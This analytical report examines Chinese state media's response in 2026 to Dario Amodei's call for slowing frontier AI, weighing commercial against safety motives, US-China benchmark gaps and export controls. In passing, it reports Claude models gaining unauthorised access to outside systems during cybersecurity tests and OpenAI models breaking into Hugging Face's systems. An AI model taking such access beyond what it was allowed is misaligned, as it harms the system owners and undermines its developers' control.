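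Two other details would have meant more to a Chinese reader than to a foreign one. The opening sentence describes the essay as an apparent appeal against "involution", the Chinese term for competition so fierce that it wears everyone out. Beijing has campaigned against involution in its own industries, so this was a rather sympathetic way to describe a proposal that the commentary went on to reject. The "tech right" in the headline, which the body of the commentary never explains, usually means the Silicon Valley figures who allied themselves with Donald Trump. That description fits Musk at least loosely, but it is a poor fit for Amodei, since Trump dismissed his call and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, attacked it.

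### The report of 14 September

The first English article, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), appeared a few minutes after midnight on 14 September, after its reporters had spent Sunday collecting reactions. The motive in its headline differs from the one in the Chinese commentary, which does not mention Anthropic's business.

The reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. The count shows that China was more than a passing subject, but Amodei's sentence about widening America's lead is much better evidence of why he brought it up. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, called Amodei's rhetoric "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile". He also thought it contradictory, because Amodei admits that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions on its chips, computing power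 and access to models.

These aims are in tension, though not strictly contradictory. Governments often negotiate with a rival while trying to stay stronger than it. Xiang's point would be stronger if it were about Beijing's incentives, since China gains little from joining an agreement whose other half is meant to keep it behind.

The other two experts talked mainly about money. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (AI for robots and other machines) at an institute in Shenzhen, once worked with Amodei. He argued that technology companies have strong short-term reasons to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide the future of nations, he said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which gives it more political influence, keeps competitors out and raises its valuation. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua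 University's Institute for AI International Governance, said that Chinese open models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and popularity with developers, and that Amodei therefore wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect his advantage.

Liu's account could apply to almost any AI company that warns of danger, whether or not it mentions China. Xiao explains why Anthropic in particular would want the restrictions, but says little about why the company would also ask for limits on American developers.

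The reporters also cited Western critics for support. They cited a BBC report that some observers thought the essay "less about safety than about consolidating control over AI technology". The same report included a complaint by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya that Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. The reporters also noted, citing the Associated Press, that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

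The Global Times used The Atlantic less carefully. It says the magazine "raised similar questions", but the passages it quotes describe what "some people", "the skeptics" and "the accelerationists" think, without showing that the magazine agrees. The Western critics in the report complain that Amodei wants too much power for his own company. None of them accuses him of trying to contain China, and it is the Chinese experts who connect the issue to national rivalry.

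The report ends with a defence of Chinese openness. It puts downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion and quotes Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who told CNBC that China was winning the AI race with open-weight models. Delangue was a good person to quote, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

In one foreign account of the report, Stan incorrectly wrote that China's Commerce Ministry had called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Global Times dates the ministry's statement to several days before the essay and presents it as a reply to Washington's accusations of distillation. Stan seems to have mistaken a reply to the US government for a reply to Amodei.

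### Real risks, with American examples

The paper's fullest admission that AI is dangerous came at the end of the same day. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports that leading American AI companies had repeatedly disclosed safety problems over the past month. She writes that Anthropic had found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and had documented people using Claude for fraud, surveillance and attempted biological misuse. She also reports that OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules, which means that the model could open new routes to severe harm if people misused it or failed to control it.

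This is much closer to Amodei's argument than to the claim that safety is a cover. If American models had begun to act beyond their developers' intentions, as Chen's article suggests, the head of an American AI company had good reason to be alarmed. She mainly criticizes Washington. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, told her that fear of China was taking up more of the attention in US policy and pushing safety and governance aside. Many American supporters of a slowdown had the same complaint about Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, whom Chen quotes on the need to stay ahead of China.

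But all her examples of danger are American. She writes that the Chinese authorities have refined their regulations as the industry has grown. Her summary of Anthropic's report on misuse refers only to "threat actors". A few days earlier, the Global Times had run an article on the Foreign Ministry's objections to an Anthropic report about alleged China-linked activity, very probably the same report.

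Chinese state media had been slightly more forthcoming elsewhere about risks at home. In Huanqiu's article of 6 August, Wang Yiwei of Renmin University defended China's decision to release open models but said that the country should face the safety risks this creates and control them through rules and cooperation. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the Global Times who now writes a personal column, conceded less and called it "pure nonsense" that Chinese open models might be more likely to escape control than closed American ones.

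### The American camps for and against slowing down

By 16 September the Global Times had to explain why Washington had rejected a plan that supposedly served American interests. Trump and Johnson did not want AI companies to slow down, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the need to stay ahead of China. In the article by Qi, Chinese experts respond that the disagreement is superficial. They argue that Amodei's "slow down" and the politicians' "no moratorium" both come from "protectionist instincts", and that both camps want to contain China and preserve American dominance.

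Guancha had made a more modest version of this point two days earlier, under a headline to the effect that Americans bring up China whether or not they want to slow AI down. Its article compared Amodei's worries about a Chinese lead with Trump's determination to keep America's, and correctly observed that neither man can discuss AI without mentioning China. The experts in the Global Times went further and treated this shared concern about China as a shared aim.

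The politicians cite China as a reason not to slow down, whereas Amodei cites it as a reason to limit the slowdown. Under Amodei's approach, American companies would accept outside evaluators and limits on their progress, while the politicians would let them regulate themselves, which Johnson said they could do. Both camps might support chip controls, but they had a real disagreement about what American companies should do.

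Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. If he is right, the proposal would not slow American companies, and its only practical effect would be pressure on China. His prediction can be checked against what the companies do. Amodei gives a similar reason for wanting a common rule, but Ma concludes from the same incentives that nobody is sincere about slowing down.

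Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a "face-saving" excuse for firms that had invested huge sums without gaining an overwhelming advantage. In support, the article cites the 2.7 percent performance gap between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and JPMorgan's finding that Chinese open models had come close to the frontier at much lower cost. JPMorgan also wrote that the United States still led in capability. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, thought Americans expected other countries to treat them the way they would treat others.

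### The "investigation" of 18 September

Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) makes the longest case against the companies. Its reporters say they examined the executives' arguments, reviewed published reports about their companies and interviewed Chinese technology analysts. They conclude that the motive is "maintaining market dominance" rather than altruistic concern about safety. Despite the word "Investigates" in the title, most of the evidence was already public, and the new material is the analysts' interpretation of it.

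Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, described the call as a move by the front-runners to turn a short-lived technical lead into lasting barriers for everyone else, changing from "racers" into "rule-setters". This doesn't fit well with Li's suggestion two days earlier that the companies were covering up a disappointing return on their investments. The two accounts are compatible if the lead is real but shrinking, because a company in that position would gain the most from setting the rules quickly.

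The reporters' first piece of evidence is timing. Citing Reuters, they write that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion in a share sale that would value it at around $2 trillion, and that Amodei's essay appeared the day after those plans became public. Zhang suggested that the company could use talk of safety to present slower revenue growth as "responsible leadership". That is possible, but the essay also came four days after Coxon's resignation and during a political uproar about AI risk, so we can't tell from the date alone which of these events Amodei was responding to.

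Next they point to Anthropic's purchases of computing power, which include:

- a $35 billion deal with Lambda
- a $45 billion agreement with Nscale
- payments of about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX
- more than $100 billion for Amazon Web Services over ten years

The reporters argue that a company that believed in slowing down would act on that belief, and they cite The Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work. That observation is fair, but the contracts are weaker evidence, because Anthropic needs computers to serve its customers and do safety research. Amodei also had not promised to halt training or to slow down alone.

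The third part of the argument is about regulation. The paper quotes Sacks, who told people to stop pretending that the motive was "purely altruistic" and called the proposal regulatory capture. The reporters connect this with the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, which holds that industries seek regulation that protects them from competition. Liu Dian of Fudan University says the rules might slow challengers more than leaders, because only the largest companies can easily afford safety tests, outside audits and compliance departments.

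This is the most substantial argument in the five articles, because it includes a mechanism and holds even if Amodei is sincere. But it applies better to American start-ups than to China. A US law requiring embedded evaluators would bind companies the United States can regulate, and DeepSeek could keep training models in Hangzhou without admitting evaluators. To hurt Chinese developers, the United States would have to use the chip controls and other restrictions, or keep their models out of the American market.

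Citing Sacks was also awkward for the Global Times. It presented Sacks, who served the Trump administration and opposed the slowdown, as an American who had seen through the plan. But two days earlier, the paper had described opponents of a slowdown in Washington as the other half of a single effort to contain China.

The reporters also quoted Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who called China the "largest and most open supplier in the global AI ecosystem" and said it had long ceased to be a variable that others could exclude. The paper's Chinese commentary of 13 September contains practically the same sentence, but calls China only "one of" the largest and most open suppliers. Wang may have supplied the line for the commentary or borrowed it afterwards. Either way, his remark is not independent support for the paper's view.

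### National rivalry and company profit

The Chinese commentary accuses Amodei of serving Washington's hegemony. The first English report emphasises Anthropic's commercial interests, while Chen's article returns to national rivalry. Qi's experts see both motives, and the investigation begins with market dominance and turns to American hegemony in its second half. Editorial reasons may partly explain these differences, since the last two articles appeared in the paper's business section and the commercial charge let its English-language writers quote Western critics.

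The restrictions on China serve both motives. If Chinese companies can't buy the best chips or distil Claude, the United States keeps its lead and Anthropic faces weaker competition. Liu Shaoshan linked the two motives on 14 September, saying that talk of a Chinese threat serves American geopolitical aims and makes the leading companies seem more valuable.

These motives explain the call for a slowdown much less well. A government interested only in staying ahead of China would want American companies to go as fast as possible, which was roughly Trump's position. A company interested only in profit might welcome rules that burden its smaller American competitors, but a weaker American industry would not obviously help Washington. Neither motive easily explains why Amodei would invite outsiders into Anthropic and give them the right to publish unfavourable findings, unless he thought the gain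 in trust was worth the embarrassment.

Hu's column of 14 September, *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (Hu, 2026), avoids this problem by saying he believed Amodei did want to remove the risks of AI, which the paper's own articles mostly deny. In his view, Anthropic had moved fastest in developing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and the agents' risks had grown at least as fast as their usefulness. He mentioned acquaintances who install the agent program OpenClaw only on a separate computer so that it can't steal their bank passwords. He argued that such dangers had become real inside American laboratories and had forced Amodei to speak out.

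But Hu also thought that Amodei was still hostile to China and wanted to make the slowdown a "cage" for its AI. He argued that Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind and far cheaper, so American companies needed China to slow down too. In Hu's view, Amodei had no power to make China slow down, so he had to persuade the US government to do it. Hu called this shooting two eagles with one arrow.

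Hu also exaggerates. He writes of "dark things" in Amodei's heart and calls him the most anti-China figure in American AI. He adds that even Altman had not publicly attacked Chinese open models, although Altman's company, OpenAI, had accused Chinese developers earlier in the year of distilling its models. Still, one person can sincerely fear AI, be hostile to the Chinese government and have a commercial interest, and Hu's account explains more of the essay than either of the Global Times's accusations.

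### Other state media

The Global Times seems to have run the campaign against the essay largely on its own. On 14 September People's Daily Online reprinted the paper's first English report in full, with credit, but this was not a judgment by the People's Daily. Three days later the Russian state outlet Sputnik picked up the same report in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua and the English-language China Daily do not appear to have published commentaries on the essay. It is less clear whether the People's Daily or the state broadcaster CCTV commented in their own names.

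Several of these outlets had already made the same general argument against the US government before Amodei's call for a slowdown. On 8 July, Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real 'supervillain' of global AI?", 2026). It argues that Washington used "safety" to keep advanced models from other countries and so preserve its technical lead. One of its examples is the June order that restricted two of Anthropic's own models. Although this example shows Anthropic as a target of US policy, the article also portrays the company as an instrument of that policy, criticising it for barring Chinese users and for reportedly putting code that monitored them into its programming tool.

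A month later CCTV News's *蓝厅观察丨美国筑起AI墙* (2026) accused Washington of using safety as a pretext for monopoly, in almost the same terms the Global Times used in September. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) complained on 7 August that American politicians had blamed China, without evidence, for local opposition to data centres. On 13 August, People's Daily Overseas Edition's *在AI领域筑墙设垒，美国困住的是谁？* (2026) criticised new US limits on foreign robots and power equipment and asked whom America was really trapping behind its walls.

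The accusation that Americans use safety to hold China back therefore existed before 12 September, and the Global Times only had to aim it at a new target. This makes the newspaper's quick response less surprising, and its first commentary poor evidence that it considered Amodei's argument afresh. The accusation could still be correct, and his essay gave it more support than most American texts would have.

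State media's portrayal of American technology companies had changed more. In August, CCTV News praised OpenAI, Google and others for signing the open letter in defence of open models, and quoted Musk's view that banning Chinese models would not stop China from becoming a leader in AI. The broadcaster presented them as sensible businesspeople resisting a paranoid government. Five weeks later, after Altman and Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay, the Global Times counted them among the supporters of a Cold War script.

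## Whether Chinese competition explains Anthropic's call

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies because their open models had begun to challenge his own. This is right only if Chinese rivals threaten Anthropic's business, Amodei's proposals would protect it, and he made them for that reason. Benchmarks, prices and the terms of the proposals can show whether the first two conditions hold, but not why he made the proposals, because people often profit from policies they would have supported anyway. The best evidence about his reasons is what Anthropic asked for before September and what it has been willing to give up.

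### How far behind the Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. For early 2026, it found that open-weight models, the strongest of which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of 4 months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index.

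The shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese developers were catching up. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a gain of 8 points would take almost seven months. The frontier was probably moving faster than usual in early 2026, in which case a four-month lag was about as large a gap in ability as a seven-month lag had been before.

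The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the gap at about eight months after testing DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains the method, which comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results.

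On the scale they used, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, Opus would have about a 75 percent chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93 percent chance.

DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference between that result and CAISI's. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics competitions and nearly matched it on a set of graduate-level science questions. It did much worse on problems that developers can't easily prepare for: it scored 46 percent to Opus's 63 on a partly secret set of abstract puzzles, and 44 percent to 60 on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI belongs to a government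 with a stake in the answer, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so its figure is more believable than DeepSeek's.

Chinese state media prefer to give the US-China AI gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny, but the published percentages can't all measure the same quantity. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in March and called it "effectively closed", as MeriTalk (2026) reported. Yet analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence called 6 percent a record low in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) then put the gap at around 3 percent in October, "the lowest on record".

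Percentage gaps also shrink as both models approach full marks. On CAISI's science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent, a gap of only six points, but DeepSeek's model made two and a half times as many mistakes. A company that leaves a model to work unsupervised will care more about the number of mistakes than the gap in scores.

The Chinese model most likely to have worried Anthropic before September was Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it was by far the largest open-weight model, and that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that some analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks.

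Kimi K3 did worse in government tests of its hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test in which a model is given a known software flaw and has to build a working attack from it. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. By early December Moonshot had a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

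Chinese developers seem to have kept up with rapid American progress without narrowing the gap. In January 2025, Amodei estimated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Fifteen months later, CAISI found about the same lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The capabilities of Chinese models therefore gave Anthropic no obvious new reason to fear Chinese competition in September 2026.

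### Price and adoption

A model that is eight months behind can still attract customers if it costs less. CAISI looked for an American model that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above. Chinese models are therefore cheap mainly in comparison with the best American ones, and a customer with simple needs could find a similar model from OpenAI.

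Because Kimi K3's weights are open, any company with suitable computers can run the model and sell access to it. Competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the machines. Anthropic can lose business this way even if Moonshot earns little.

Some well-known American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor has used one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Cursor's use of Kimi is probably more worrying for Anthropic, because Amodei has long presented programming as one of Claude's great strengths.

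Chinese models were also getting better at programming. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks by itself. But we can't tell from two company names how much those companies spend on Chinese models, or whether they use Claude less.

Download counts are even weaker evidence. The Global Times cited more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, but downloads are free, and one developer or automated system can make thousands of them.

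In May, four months before the call, Anthropic publicly described much the same danger that Xiao thinks it feared. *2028* (2026), its policy paper on competition between the United States and China, describes a possible bad outcome in 2028 in which "cheaper and still effective" Chinese models support a fast-growing part of the world economy. But the paper also played down the threat. It says that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier models, and that investors doubted whether the Chinese companies could make money, which a company preparing to sell shares has an interest in saying.

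The threat from Chinese competitors was real, mostly at the cheaper end of the market, but it was not Anthropic's most pressing one. Anthropic was already profitable and, as Karpf notes, was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Its closest rivals in capability were American. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first on Epoch's index with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched Claude Fable 5.1.

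### Who gains and loses from the proposals

| Proposal | Possible gain for Anthropic | Possible cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling China chips and chipmaking equipment | Weaker Chinese models | Few direct costs, since the lost sales are Nvidia's and the toolmakers' |
| Crackdown on distillation | Rivals can no longer train cheaply on Claude's answers | More checks on its own customers |
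| Stronger security for model weights | Less risk of theft | Security spending and slower research |
| Embedded evaluators | Public trust, and equal burdens on rivals if the law requires them | Embarrassing findings, leaks and delays |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | Rivals can't quickly overtake it | Later releases and a smaller lead over Chinese models |

The restrictions on China would help Anthropic. The crackdown on distillation has the most direct commercial value, since American agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of training on Claude's outputs. The chip controls would cost other American companies far more than Anthropic, and they could stay effective for some time. Anthropic's May paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026)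 puts the overall American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. But the controls would also benefit OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, and they wouldn't help Anthropic compete with those companies.

Export controls can also backfire on a company that sells software abroad. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls as an under secretary of commerce, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that excessive controls encourage buyers to switch to other countries' products and those countries to develop them. He was writing about the restrictions Washington imposed on Anthropic's own models in the summer. A foreign bank that loses access to Claude overnight has a good reason to choose a Chinese model it can run on its own computers. Anthropic still asked for more controls on China afterward, but these were controls on chips and distillation, which mainly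 burden others.

Inspection would hurt Anthropic more, because evaluators with company laptops and a right to publish could report a serious failure at a bad time, such as the week before a share sale, and might persuade the company to delay a release. Karpf is right that a law requiring evaluators everywhere would impose on competitors something Anthropic had already accepted. But the law would give Anthropic an advantage only if it could comply more easily than its competitors, and OpenAI and Google could comply just as easily.

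The Global Times's experts worried about small companies, but Anthropic's proposed rules from June exempt most of them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking each used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. That threshold would be a strange choice if Anthropic had designed the rules mainly to burden Chinese developers, although Kimi K3 is much larger and may well be above it.

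Xiao's explanation accounts least well for the slowdown itself. If American companies hold back finished models while Chinese companies carry on, the Chinese models become more competitive. A company mainly afraid of DeepSeek and Moonshot would ask for the restrictions without the slowdown, roughly as Anthropic did in May. A common limit could still suit a company that wanted to keep its lead over American rivals. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant to reassure other companies, but his critics could quote it as evidence of a commercial motive.

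Karpf calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". That is a fair description of the China restrictions but too simple for the other proposals.

### The planned share sale

Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing with the Securities and Exchange Commission in early June, The Decoder reported. At the planned valuation of around $2 trillion, investors would be paying mostly for future growth, and cheap Chinese models could slow that growth. A government that kept those models weak would protect the value of Anthropic's shares.

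Yet the rest of the essay is an unusual way to promote shares. Amodei told prospective shareholders that the company's products might soon be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that it should release improvements more slowly, and that outsiders would be free to publish its failures. Some investors may take such warnings as proof of how powerful the technology is, as Liu Shaoshan suggested in the Global Times, while others will think of lawsuits. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger, so the listing is a possible motive both for making the call and for keeping quiet.

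Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he is "not worried enough to delay going public". That is a good argument against treating Amodei as a disinterested advocate for public safety, but it doesn't show that he invented the danger. In Amodei's theory, a careful company has to succeed commercially before others will copy it, and in November he wrote that this works better for the leading company. The theory may be right, but it is also very convenient, since it can justify almost anything that makes Anthropic bigger.

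### What Anthropic asked for before September

Amodei was campaigning for chip controls before DeepSeek caused stocks to fall. On 6 January 2025, two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, he published an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and called for strong export controls.

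He defended the controls again at the end of that month, in his essay on DeepSeek. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought China would have such systems too if it could get the chips, and might devote more talent and money to their military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time. He wrote that the controls were meant to prevent military dominance, not to "duck the competition" or deny China the medical and economic benefits of AI. He also thought people had greatly exaggerated the threat DeepSeek posed to American AI leadership.

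Anthropic maintained this position. In Senate testimony that December, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) said that China meaningfully lagged only in computing power and accused its AI labs of using distillation to "freeload" on American work. The May 2026 paper set a target of a 12 to 24 month lead in capabilities by 2028. It called on Washington to stop chip smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, punish distillation, and promote American AI abroad. The last request is openly commercial, though it may also have strategic merit.

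In a June essay, Amodei also called for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny their adversaries access to them. The Decoder's headline compared the essay to a "Cold War playbook". Three months later, Reuters used the same phrase in its translation of the Global Times's complaint.

This record weakens part of Amodei's case. He wanted nearly all of the China restrictions 20 months before he presented them, in September, as a way to make room for a slowdown. He had no slowdown in mind at first, so making room for one cannot be his original reason. The Chinese experts who see a settled wish to hold China back are right about that. The wish seems to have come from his fear of what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI, and he had stated it before Chinese models were much of a commercial problem for him.

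The same record does not show that Amodei's safety reasons are insincere. A wish that stayed the same from January 2025 to September 2026 can't explain why his view of how fast American companies should go changed in September. That view had been changing in steps. Through 2025, Anthropic supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block or withdraw dangerous models, and said that stricter measures might become necessary "relatively soon". The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July, and the call to slow down came in September. He was also working on the risks of AI by 2016, before he had Anthropic or Claude to protect.

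In January 2025 Amodei thought that AI's ability to help build better AI might turn a temporary American lead into a lasting one. Anthropic's May 2026 paper made the same point about computing power, which would produce better algorithms and then "a durable lead in AI itself". By September recursive self-improvement had become his first reason for slowing down. These positions are compatible, because the process that gives the leader an advantage may also get out of control. Still, it is awkward that Anthropic was promoting the advantage only four months before it emphasised the danger. The concern is less likely to have been invented for the September call, since the June essay had already listed automated AI research among four risks that the government should test for.

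Anthropic also defended the restrictions on safety grounds. It argued in its May paper that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models faster and with fewer precautions, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. This is plausible, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would keep racing each other even if China were two years behind. Unlike the May paper, the September essay tried to offer a remedy for that.

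The timing of Anthropic's call is weak evidence of its motive, because events that fit different motives happened close together. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the same day that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. The American agencies published their distillation accusations on 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon resigned. Both dates therefore brought a reason to fear Chinese competition and a reason to fear AI. The listing plans also became public the day before the essay.

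The July petition is more helpful because many of the people who signed it worked for Anthropic's competitors. It warned about automated AI research and had more than 1,300 signatories, all employees of frontier companies. Those at competitors may have been concerned about the value of their own shares, but they had no reason to help Anthropic sell Claude.

### Anthropic's answer to the charge of regulatory capture

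In the September essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, and has tried to put "prudence over profit". This appeal to character will persuade only those who already trust him.

Amodei gives a better answer in his November essay, where he describes what the rules should contain. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He therefore rejects most of what an established company seeking protection would normally want, which is a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields compliant companies from lawsuits. If Congress followed his advice, Anthropic could comply with federal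 law and still lose a lawsuit or face a tougher rule in California.

The answer has limits. Anthropic's June framework would let Congress override state laws if the federal rules were at least as strict, so the company doesn't object to a single standard in principle. Large companies can also afford lawyers in 50 states more easily than small ones can. And the answer concerns American regulation, so it doesn't address Xiao's complaint about chips and access to American models. On those issues, Anthropic asks the government to weaken its foreign competitors directly and gives national security as the reason.

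Amodei also claims that Anthropic has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules than Amodei, agrees that this sometimes happens. He adds that at other times Anthropic does not do the right thing, and that outsiders often can't tell whether it had a choice.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

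The best test of Xiao's explanation would come if Washington adopted the China restrictions but refused Anthropic's other requests. Amodei backs three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. If Congress passed them and Anthropic then stopped pressing for limits on how fast American companies develop AI, Xiao's explanation would look much stronger. It would look weaker if Congress rejected the bills and Anthropic still pressed for binding limits on itself. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, before it had won any of the measures it wanted, which counts a little in its favour.

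A delay that lost Anthropic sales would also be evidence of its motive, provided that outsiders could confirm the reason for the delay. For example, Anthropic might finish a model that would beat OpenAI's, then hold it back for three months while OpenAI kept selling. If Anthropic's evaluators reported that a safety problem was the reason, a wish to protect its market could hardly explain the delay. A delay caused by a shortage of computers would not be evidence of caution, even if the company described it that way.

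A prospectus or internal messages may be more candid than essays. American law makes companies liable for misleading investors, so a prospectus must describe competitors carefully. A prospectus that named Chinese open-weight models as a leading threat to revenue would support the commercial explanation, especially if internal messages linked that threat to the September proposals. Without that link, it would show only that Anthropic sees those models as competition.

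Anthropic's attitude to a bargain with Beijing would be harder to interpret. If Amodei put safety before everything else, he might accept looser chip controls in return for a Chinese slowdown that inspectors could verify. In November he instead wanted to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". A company protecting its market would take that position, but so would someone who sincerely feared both uncontrolled AI and the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei had been describing his fear of the Party in public since January 2025.

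## The Chinese government's replies and its October 2026 AI guidance

Any agreement to slow down would need the Chinese government's consent, which the Global Times cannot give or refuse. On 14 September, the government replied to Amodei's essay in three sentences after a Reuters reporter asked about it at the Foreign Ministry's regular briefing. A policy document in October gave a better indication of whether China would slow down, although it was not a reply to Amodei.

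### Guo Jiakun's answer

The reporter told the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called on AI companies to slow frontier development, and that Amodei thought a Chinese advantage would endanger American national security. In his full answer, transcribed in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), Guo called AI "a consequential technology for the wellbeing of all humanity" and said that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder sound global governance and were in nobody's interest.

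Guo did not say whether China would slow AI development or consider doing so, or whether anyone should. He answered other questions at the same briefing more directly. When Reuters asked about a report that Iran had obtained satellite images of an American base from Chinese entities, he objected to people using the situation "to throw mud at China". He also promised closer cooperation when an Indonesian reporter asked about a proposal for joint industrialisation among the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies.

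The Chinese version is less clear about what he was criticising. *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as condemning 散播各种威胁叙事, literally "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". The ministry's English word, "fear-mongering", is a more open accusation of bad faith, although the Chinese verb for "spreading" is also used for rumours.

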